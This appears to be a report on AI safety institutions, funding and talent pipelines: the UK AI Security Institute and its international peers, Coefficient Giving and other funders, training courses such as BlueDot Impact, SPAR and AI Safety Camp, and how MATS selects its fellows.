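Since December 2025 AISI has coordinated an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), its ten members include the US, the EU, Singapore, Canada, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member. The main bodies differ greatly in their purpose and in what they can require of companies.

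| Body | Main function | Size | Power over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models, researches safeguards, funds outside research | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed | Tests models and develops standards | About $10 million a year | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Applies the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models | About 50 people on AI safety | Can demand information, test models and seek fines |
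| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Researches and develops ways of testing AI | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represents Chinese institutes abroad and advises the government | Almost no staff of its own | None |

The US body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is about an eighth of AISI's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. However, the US government has much more power over the companies than its testing body does. Earlier in 2026, the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

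The EU AI Office is the only one of the five with legal powers of its own to examine models. It is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. But legal access is of limited use without people who can design good tests, and the Office has fewer technical specialists than AISI. It buys in some of its expertise, including from METR.

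Singapore's institute concentrates on research, and the country has brought American and Chinese researchers together, as it did for the Singapore Consensus. In China, regulators hold the power over companies. One of them, the Cyberspace Administration, reviews chatbots before companies release them to the public.

### Does AISI depend too much on the companies?

Like METR, AISI has a reason to go easy on the companies whose cooperation it needs, but its record is somewhat reassuring. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and companies can fix these only if someone reports them frankly. In November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, also wrote to the prime minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They saw no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for much more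 capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports.

These are weaker tests of independence than they may seem. The letter was about the industry's methods in general. The Mythos results supported Anthropic's view that the model was too powerful for general release, so AISI did not have to contradict the company to publish them. The strongest evidence of independence would be AISI publishing a damaging finding about a named model against the developer's wishes.

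Outsiders also cannot easily check what AISI leaves unpublished. When asked which companies had provided models before release, a minister replied that the government does not give a running commentary on testing (Parallel Parliament). If AISI publishes nothing about a model, the public cannot tell whether the model passed the tests or AISI never received it. Even Parliament has had trouble getting answers. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons business committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet, then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

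The clearest failure of voluntary access came that same month, and the US government was partly responsible. The Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already declined to share Mythos 5.1, and told AISI that no organisation outside the US had it. AISI did not lose all access, however. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

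On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others. He also conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

In November the same committee of MPs called for a law that would guarantee access to models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation also does not ensure that companies will report incidents or act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from their own. The committee wants a separate regulator that could delay a release or pause dangerous training, while AISI supplies the technical evidence (Society for Computers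 & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). Keeping the two apart makes sense because engineers may speak more openly to a research body that cannot punish their employer.

Such a law would help if a company preferred not to cooperate, but it would help less if the US government told an American company to keep a model in the United States. Britain could then ban the company from selling the model in the UK, but it could not make the company hand the model over, and a ban would deprive British businesses of a product that their foreign competitors could use.

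## Who pays, with Coefficient Giving as the case

AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and some governments give grants, as Britain does through the Alignment Project. Most nonprofits in the field rely on philanthropy, and most of that money comes through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

Coefficient Giving finds projects for donors to fund in AI, global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving (2025) wrote that the couple had committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that they set up a separate organisation instead of hiring staff at their own foundation, and that they always meant other donors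 to use its research.

Donors other than Good Ventures have started to give through Coefficient Giving. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its giving to all causes in 2025 at over $1 billion, including over $200 million from these donors. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the first $300 million or so of outside money went mostly to global health, so the AI work probably depends even more on the couple behind Good Ventures than the totals suggest.

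### What it gives to AI safety

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. The description of these figures does not mention governance grants, so the funder's total for AI may be higher.

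These are commitments, and grantees receive some of the money much later. For example, a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, covers three years. Other published totals differ. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, gives $400 million for 2025, the sum of public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks.

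The growth in 2026 was faster than Coefficient Giving had expected. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might concentrate on starting organisations that would need time before they could use much money. Coefficient Giving has since approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who has also been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years.

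Coefficient Giving picks causes by how important they are, how little money they already attract, and how much additional money could achieve. Within AI safety it relies mostly on judgement, since nobody can measure how much a grant reduces the chance of a catastrophe. It expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets.

Coefficient Giving also turns down some projects for reasons unrelated to quality. Julian Hazell, who worked there for two and a half years, writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that funders sometimes have firm preferences against things a grantmaker would like to support. He rarely found this a serious problem but knows others who did, though he gives no examples. Applicants may not be able to tell whether a rejection reflects the project, the donors' preferences or a lack of staff time.

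### From application to renewal

Some grants begin with an application, and others renew an earlier grant. Coefficient Giving also decides that an organisation ought to exist and looks for someone to found it, which Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* now does through a public call. An application usually goes through these steps:

1. The applicant responds to a published call. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a deadline in January 2026, asked first for an expression of interest.
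2. A grantmaker investigates the plan and the people behind it.
3. The grantmaker may suggest changes, such as a larger budget, an extra hire or a shorter grant. Part of the money may depend on reaching agreed milestones.
4. The grantmaker writes a recommendation. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person.
5. When the grantee wants to renew or expand the grant, a grantmaker looks at its plans again.

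Coefficient Giving can approve a grant very quickly. It took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, to approve $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Few applicants have a Fields Medal, so his case is weak evidence of how long others wait.

Renewals vary just as much. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) that staff can't investigate every grantee's new needs every few months. Some organisations wait in a queue even though Coefficient Giving thinks they are doing well. A colleague adds that staff can renew some grants very quickly but spend longer on others, helping the grantee with strategy and hiring.

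### Several recommenders, and small grants to individuals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and relies on several people's judgement. It hires recommenders temporarily. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and has been one of them, says they investigate for a month or two. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* describes the algorithm developed for SFF, called the S-process:

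1. Each recommender ranks the projects in order of priority.
2. Each funder decides how much weight to give each recommender.
3. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Two funders with $10 million and $5 million to give would pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project.

A project can therefore get money because one trusted recommender likes it, even if the others rank it low. But applicants have to wait for a round to finish. SFF closed its 2026 rounds between April and July and planned to announce the results between September and November. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka started in 2026, uses the same algorithm but plans a round about every three months. Its funders include Tallinn and Moskovitz.

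The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave much smaller grants, many of them to individuals. Most of its managers had other jobs in the field and made grants part time. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was about $42,000, and the total was about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026.

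LTFF closed in 2026. Its outgoing lead explains that the managers had found more valuable things to do, and that grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics created legal work and risk for the charity that housed the fund. About $2.8 million of its remaining money was set aside for existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

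The successor has full-time staff, accepts applications at any time and will typically make grants below $150,000. It argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. The fund has no track record yet, and the donation platform Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it won't carry over its evaluation of LTFF to the new fund.

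### What depends on one funder

The table uses Coefficient Giving's own figures for its grants and the bulletin's estimates for the rest.

| Funder | How it gives | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Staff investigate or create projects | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises major donors and runs its own funds | $60 million | $350 million |
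| OpenAI Foundation | Makes grants; owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Makes grants and investments | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders rank applications | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Funds mainly academic research | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | Recommenders rank applications | None | $20 million |

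On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 70% of the money in 2025 and would provide a little over half in 2026. The 2026 share is much less certain, partly because the estimate for Longview simply doubles its growth in the first half of the year.

A funder this large influences what researchers study. Jake Mendel, who works on technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for example by writing calls that describe the research he wants or by pitching agendas to promising researchers. After one such call in 2025, the team's giving rose from $46 million to $157 million. Researchers who need a grant have a reason to propose something the call describes. Berger acknowledges the danger of treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" who carry out the funder's plan.

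Organisations that Coefficient Giving will not support have far less money to compete for. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, so a group that wants to restrict AI development might win funding from SFF. But SFF's budget is at most about 4% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit. Even organisations in good standing with Coefficient Giving look for other funders, and Muehlhauser concedes that other funding is scarcer.

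Dependence also makes it harder to get independent advice. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* recommends grantmaking as potentially one of the most effective careers for people who suit it. It discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that the review includes interviews with Coefficient Giving's staff. Berger also discloses that his wife works at MATS, a grantee whose results he praises in his letter. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and disclosing them helps, but evidence from people without a stake in the answer is still worth seeking.

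There is also a good case for concentration. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and its staff have seen which ones worked. They also see private information about grantees that other donors don't. It can support a project like Resolution on a scale that most funders in the table couldn't afford. It also funded AI safety when hardly anyone else would. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to the student side project that became MATS.

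Not all of Coefficient Giving's early choices were good. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post thinks its grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight. When one funder dominates, its mistakes affect the whole field, and few others have the money to correct them. The strongest argument for concentration is the main funder's expertise, but sharing information would keep much of that benefit while leaving more than one funder to decide. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF why it had not funded each applicant, so that SFF would know which projects were merely waiting in a queue.

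### The shortage of grantmakers

Hazell estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on this estimate in March 2026 and has little confidence in it. When he includes programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs, he gets 70 to 90. The bulletin's staff figures add up to about 110, but they seem to include people who don't investigate grants. If 30 to 60 people distribute $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $17 million to $33 million.

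Hazell often saw plausibly fundable proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Coefficient Giving also closed its AI governance call partly to free staff to create new organisations. Muehlhauser argues that if it hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually stay in an account for another year.

Muehlhauser was recruiting when he wrote this, and several readers were sceptical. Alexander named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't find such groups if SFF's temporary recommenders could do so in a month or two. Muehlhauser declined to discuss specific groups but gave general reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving rates well can still be short of money. It may want money from other funders,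 have good uses for extra money that fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or be waiting for a review.

Another reader calculated that the field had only about 28 people for every grantmaker, which seemed manageable. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant number is how many people could work on AI safety if they had funding. Finding a founder and helping to start an organisation also takes much longer than judging an application.

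The shortage therefore explains delays more convincingly for new organisations and unfamiliar applicants than for well-known groups, whose checks a funder can shorten. Coefficient Giving has shortened its checks and still says staff time is its main constraint. LTFF's outgoing lead disagrees that evaluation hours are the largest constraint. The lead thinks the field is worse at noticing important ideas that others have overlooked, and that full-time grantmakers spend too little time doing the kind of work they judge.

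### Whether beginners can do the job

The dispute about junior grantmakers began partly because the advice was inconsistent. Hazell had written that Coefficient Giving struggled to find relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Alexander objected that job advertisements should say so, because otherwise thousands of capable people would waste time applying. Muehlhauser replied that general grantmaking roles often suit people straight out of university, and named four such hires on his own team, including Hazell. All four directed a lot of money within 18 months.

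Hazell then clarified that grantmakers need not be senior, but that senior people are scarcer because someone has to manage the beginners. The four hires show that some beginners can do the work under supervision, but not that their grants turned out better than an experienced person's would have. Moving a lot of money is a poor measure of how well grants turn out. LTFF's outgoing lead thinks few grantmakers understand any area deeply without many years of earlier experience.

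Hazell took his grantmaking job after graduate school because he needed work and it was the only AI safety job open to him. He now recommends grantmaking to people who notice gaps in the field, prefer breadth to depth, judge people well and write clearly. Newcomers can also start part-time, for instance as recommenders for SFF. The drawbacks are that grantmakers rarely get to study one question for months and few outsiders see their successes.

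### New money in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new institution. By summer 2026 it had announced $130 million in grants and a plan to give $1 billion that year across all its causes, which include health and the economic effects of AI. The $250 million in the table is the bulletin's guess at how much will go to AI safety. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so some of this falls outside a narrow definition of AI safety. The foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, a company its grantees may need to criticise.

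AI companies have given little through joint schemes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists have supported since 2023.

Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff could be far larger, but most of this money has only been pledged so far. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the founders' pledges were worth about $38 billion. Their value depends on the share price, and they don't commit the money to AI safety.

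How much donors can give depends largely on whether shareholders can sell. In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still only planning to list their shares on a stock exchange (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the two listings would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of this each year, nearly $40 billion would go to all causes combined. Berger expects Coefficient Giving to advise some of these donors but says he has "basically no idea" how much they will give through it.

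This money would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. But an evaluator that refuses donations from AI company employees, as METR does, would have to ask where an intermediary's money came from and might have to turn down some of the largest new grants.

Besides making grants, funders invest in companies that sell safety products. Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving do both, though Coefficient Giving advises more grants than investments. Muehlhauser writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars, in grants and investments combined, on AI safety and governance over the next several years. Investment probably suits firms with paying customers, such as those that sell tools for testing models, but it is a poor substitute for grants to groups that publish their findings for free.

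## First steps, with BlueDot Impact's courses as the case

Philanthropists also fund training for beginners, so people can try AI safety for a few hours a week before they leave a job or change degree. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit with offices in London and San Francisco, runs free online courses of this kind. It reports on its *Technical AI Safety* course page that it has raised $71 million and trained more than 10,000 people since 2022.

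### What the courses involve

In November 2026 BlueDot Impact was taking applications for four courses: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. Most people start with AGI Strategy, which covers how AI is developing, how it could go badly and what people might do about it. The technical course goes through training methods, interpretability, evaluations, control and scalable oversight.

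A part-time participant spends two or three hours a week reading and writing, then joins about eight others for a two-hour video call with a facilitator. AGI Strategy takes 25 hours over five weeks, and Technical AI Safety takes 30 hours over six. People who can study full-time can do the same work in five or six days.

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* tells applicants, "We don't care about your CV"; staff look for drive and a readiness to act. The course pages give no acceptance rate, but in 2022 BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, or 76%. The technical course assumes some knowledge of how developers train language models, which a free two-hour course provides.

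BlueDot wants its courses to lead to jobs. Staff look for promising participants during a course and introduce some to hiring managers and fellowship leads, so anyone who wants a job has a good reason to prepare for the discussions. Graduates can also apply for grants of up to $200,000 to change career or start a project. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists an eight-week, full-time programme in San Francisco from February 2027, with flights, housing and food covered.

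### From reading groups to a large programme

The courses grew out of reading groups that a few people in Cambridge started in 2021 because they wanted to work on AI safety and couldn't find where to begin. By 2022 the alignment course had a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo, but participants got little more than a fixed reading list and a few open-ended questions. Staff did not know who had done the reading, or often even who had attended. Running the logistics took one person three months.

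BlueDot has since automated most of that work. It tracks attendance, breaks up groups that too many people skip, and tests facilitators in a mock discussion before accepting them.

The technical course has also become shorter. The alignment course that began in June 2024 ran until October and included a project. The technical course now takes six weeks at most, and the project has become a separate programme, the Project Sprint. The shorter course is easier to fit around a job, but participants can now finish it without making anything.

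### What happened to the people who took the 2022 course

People often quote the claim that 37% of BlueDot's 2022 participants went on to work full-time in AI safety. It comes from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course*, which staff published in June 2024. They judged from the original applications that 18 of the 342 people offered a place already worked in the field. In 2024 they surveyed the alumni and searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They counted 123 people working roughly full-time in the field, which is 36% of 342, slightly less than the published figure.

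BlueDot Impact does not give the survey's response rate. This matters less for the count of people who entered the field, many of whom staff could find online, than for their reasons for entering it.

Of the 105 who had entered since 2022, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot credits the course with helping them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes most of them would not have entered without the course. On this estimate, at most about 6% of the people offered a place entered the field because of the course.

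Even so, the course looks cheap. It cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total, which is £7,500 for each of those 20 people. If only half of them changed careers because of the course, it cost £15,000 for each person in that half, still far less than a researcher's annual salary.

The estimate of 20 is weak, however, because it rests on the judgement of the organisation that ran the course and on what alumni remembered two years later. Someone with no career plan that January might also have discovered AI safety anyway, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. BlueDot could have checked what the 108 applicants who got no offer went on to do. They were probably weaker candidates on average, but the comparison would have given some idea of how many people enter the field without the course.

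Newer results mostly concern the courses themselves. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 50% of participants completed a project, up from 36% in the March course. Reviewers rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, up from 42%. These figures suggest that about 28% of participants produced a high-quality project, compared with 15% in March. Attendance at the eighth session fell slightly, from 71% to 67%.

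BlueDot now makes a bolder claim on its home page, that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 training programmes, found no definition of an impactful role, no sample size and no method behind this figure. The figure is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's course pages, which mention only "100s" of graduates who now work on making AI go well, when a quarter of 10,000 graduates would be 2,500. The 25% may cover only some of the graduates, or include jobs that the other figure leaves out. The 2022 study is better evidence because readers can see how BlueDot counted.

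### Other part-time routes

| Route | Time | Cost to the participant | Selectivity | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot course | 25–30 hours | Free | 76% of applicants got an offer in 2022 | Certificate |
| BlueDot Project Sprint | 25 hours, with weekly check-ins | Free | Graduates of the technical course have priority | Published write-up |
| University group | Varies by group | Usually free | Usually open to students | Discussions, sometimes a project |
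| SPAR | 5–20 hours a week for three months | Free | 13–33% got a place in autumn 2025 | Research project with a mentor |
| AI Safety Camp | 10 hours a week for about three months | Free, but no stipend | Each project leader picks a team | Team project and presentation |
| Apart Research contest | A weekend | Usually free | Usually open | Short report |
| Independent work | Less than a week for a small project | Computing, often a few hundred dollars | None | Public write-up or code |

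Some local programmes fall outside these categories. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes a series of Saturday sessions in Australia that accepted 21 of 46 applicants, including full-time software engineers. To discourage dropouts, the organisers held a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and returned 165 dollars to those who finished.

**University groups.** Many student groups get support from Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024. Its Pathfinder programme funds organisers and pairs them with more experienced ones. Kairos reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. In 2026 Kairos received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. Members mainly get a low-cost introduction to the field and people to talk to, while organisers also learn to recruit people and run events.

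**SPAR.** Kairos also runs SPAR, in which mentors propose remote research projects and choose who joins them. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and does not require research experience. In autumn 2025 the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of getting a place, compared with 33% for those who applied to six to ten. Those who applied to more projects may also have been stronger applicants, but mentors judge each application separately, so it makes sense to send several.

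Getting in has probably become harder since then. SPAR's later 2026 round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people. That is roughly one in twelve, if each application came from a different person. Kairos says many of the additional applications were weaker, so a good applicant's chances may have fallen by less.

**AI Safety Camp** is older than SPAR and puts participants into teams. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* lists 27 projects and gives the expected workload as ten hours a week for every member. Leaders of research projects need some research experience, but one year of a doctorate is enough. The camp also welcomes projects that aim to stop or pause AI development.

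**Contests and independent work.** Apart Research's weekend contests are the quickest way to try research with a deadline. People who prefer to work alone can publish a small project online, and BlueDot Impact has written a guide to one that an experienced software engineer can complete in under a week. Grants can help pay for computing. BlueDot Impact made 77 grants, averaging about $650 and totalling just over $50,000, mostly to people connected with its courses.

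### What became of people who took part

AI Safety Camp has the most informative outside assessment. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) traced 101 participants from three earlier camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp but had since published something other than their camp project. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp. It estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

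That is close to the 6% implied by BlueDot's study, though Arb counted publications and BlueDot counted jobs. Neither study had a comparison group. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclose that Arb's directors had attended the camp. The organisers still deserve credit for publishing the unflattering estimate that the share falls to 1.6% if nobody who ignored the survey changed career because of the camp.

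Kairos has traced about 80 people from its programmes to full-time roles at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for them and staff checked each one. Kairos trained more than 600 people in its first year alone, so the 80 are at most 13% of participants. The count is conservative, and many participants are students who may not have looked for a job yet. Kairos believes a large share of the 80 owe their roles mainly to its work, partly because many had no contact with other programmes.

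One reader of Kairos's announcement worried that better safety work might let AI companies move faster. A university organiser replied that Kairos screens for people who care about making AI go well, and that it also helps people do policy and political work. The organiser argued that training one safety researcher is worthwhile even if it means accidentally training someone who makes models more capable, because the safety field is so much smaller, but the reader was not persuaded. Kairos's count can't settle the question, because it includes only people at organisations it considers to be working on safety.

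### A developer with ten free hours a week

Suppose a web developer with several years' experience has ten free hours a week and wants a technical safety job. Employers will already believe that she can write software, but they will want evidence that she understands the problems, can run a sound experiment and can finish a project that no manager assigned to her.

The technical course would take half her free time for six weeks. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer writes that the course filled many gaps in their knowledge and that the interpretability unit led them to change projects. The course could help her in the same way, but an employer would learn little from the certificate except that she is interested and reliable enough to finish.

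A Project Sprint would give the employer work to inspect. She might repeat one of METR's measurements, as earlier participants have done, and an interviewer could read her code and ask how she handled ambiguous results. Her mentor would know her only slightly, because BlueDot Impact pays mentors for about four hours of individual support per session over four sessions, or about two hours in total for each member of a group of eight. Repeating someone else's study also wouldn't show that she can choose a good question.

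A weekend contest would show that she can produce something quickly, but it would leave her little time to check the result. An employer should not give the result much weight unless she continued the project afterwards.

Working alone, she could fix a bug in TransformerLens, an open-source tool for interpretability research. If the maintainers accepted her change, people who know the software would have judged her work. But this would mostly confirm the engineering skill her career already shows. Running her own experiment would reveal more about her judgement, though she might spend months on a poor idea before anyone told her it was poor.

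SPAR would give her about 130 hours on one project and a mentor who could tell an employer how she reacted when an experiment failed. She would have the best chance of a place if she applied to at least six projects that need her engineering skills. The employer would still not know whether she can find her own research questions, because mentors propose the projects. If several people wrote the final paper, the employer would also have to ask the mentor what she contributed.

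AI Safety Camp would take all ten of her hours every week. Her project leader would also work at least ten hours a week and so would know her work well, but might have little more research experience than she does. Of 20 former participants who answered Arb's question, 14 had listed the camp on later applications, and only two of them thought it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job. University groups would suit her less because they mainly serve students.

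For someone new to the field, a sensible order is the technical course, then a small replication, then SPAR, which recommends replications to technical applicants. The three would take about 185 hours, less than five weeks of full-time work, so an employer would still have to guess how they would cope with months of full-time research on one problem.

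## The research fellowship, with MATS as the case

A full-time fellowship offers the sustained research experience that part-time projects lack. MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs one of the largest. It started in late 2021 as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and its name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. By January 2026 it had supported more than 500 researchers.

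### Twelve weeks with a mentor, then an extension

MATS groups its projects into tracks, such as empirical research, theory and policy. Each track contains several streams, each made up of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Applying to a stream is much like applying to a PhD supervisor. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the programme's largest cohort up to that point, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

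How much say fellows have over their research depends on the stream. In one cybersecurity stream, mentors set the direction and fellows choose how to pursue it. In a joint "megastream", dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. The Alignment Research Center hosts fellows in its Berkeley office, where they typically spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work.

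Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. They get more regular help from a research manager, who meets most of them weekly, gives feedback on plans and helps when a project stalls. Research managers also help with grant applications, conference submissions and career decisions. Many research managers came from other careers. The staff MATS lists include a former US diplomat, an actuary and a data analyst who spent seven years with the Seattle Mariners baseball team.

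Fellows traditionally write a research plan midway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for a paid extension of six to 12 months. MATS (2026) awards extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's two milestones. About 75% of fellows continue, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply, so nearly everyone seems to apply. Most fellows therefore spend nine to 15 months in the programme.

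The extension matters because 12 weeks is very short for research. Fellows in the spring 2024 extension told MATS that they had only just begun to build momentum in the main programme and were far from publishable results.

### What it costs, and where fellows work

According to MATS, each fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals and travel. Stipends and computing for 120 fellows add up to about $3.2 million, before the cost of housing, staff and extensions. MATS says in a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that it directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards AI safety research.

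The summer stipend works out at about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, says MATS cut the rate from $40 to $30 because of feedback from alumni. In a 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend. But people who couldn't afford to take part never became alumni, so this feedback can't show whom a lower stipend would exclude. MATS has since raised its offer, and lists a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing for the cohort that starts in January 2027.

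About half the fellows come from outside the United States. MATS can arrange a visa for Berkeley but gives no visa support for London. It can usually offer a London place to someone who has trouble getting a US visa.

Many AI safety groups share offices, which makes it easier for newcomers to meet possible collaborators and employers. MATS's two founders also co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office where Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact have given talks. FAR Labs and Constellation provide similar shared offices in Berkeley. Constellation, a nonprofit, also provides workspace for fellows in OpenAI's programme, according to Help Net Security.

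Of the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension, 45% chose to work from the LISA offices, 11% chose FAR Labs and the rest worked remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. Among those who signed up for LISA, 17% rarely or never went. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers had provided a significant part or most of the programme's value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Fellows who work remotely may therefore miss one of the main benefits.

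### How MATS chose the summer 2026 fellows

The most detailed account of selection is *MATS fellow selection*, a website with 31 statistical analyses, dated 10 May 2026. It names no author. The analyst had applicants' files and mentors' evaluations, and made recommendations for the next round, so they probably worked for MATS or on its behalf. A note about saving a problem to "project memory" suggests an AI coding assistant did some of the work. The commentary contradicts the tables in several places, so the conclusions are less reliable than the counts.

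*How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of the analyses, gives 2,203 applicants after removing duplicates. MATS selected them in three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks. A language model filtered out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and 1,991 passed.
2. A language model scored the remaining applications against written criteria. This stage removed the most people, and 804 reached the next one.
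3. Applicants chose streams, and mentors reviewed them, in many cases with an interview or a work test. Mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

For the empirical track, the second-stage score was:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

technical skills = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

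MATS also multiplied the research score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the chosen streams. An applicant who scores 8 out of 10 for research skills gains 4 points towards the total if they have worked on the stream's topic, but only 2.4 if they have worked on something distant.

| Track | Applied | Reached stage 3 | Received an offer | Offers as share of applicants |
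|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 17 | 3.8% |
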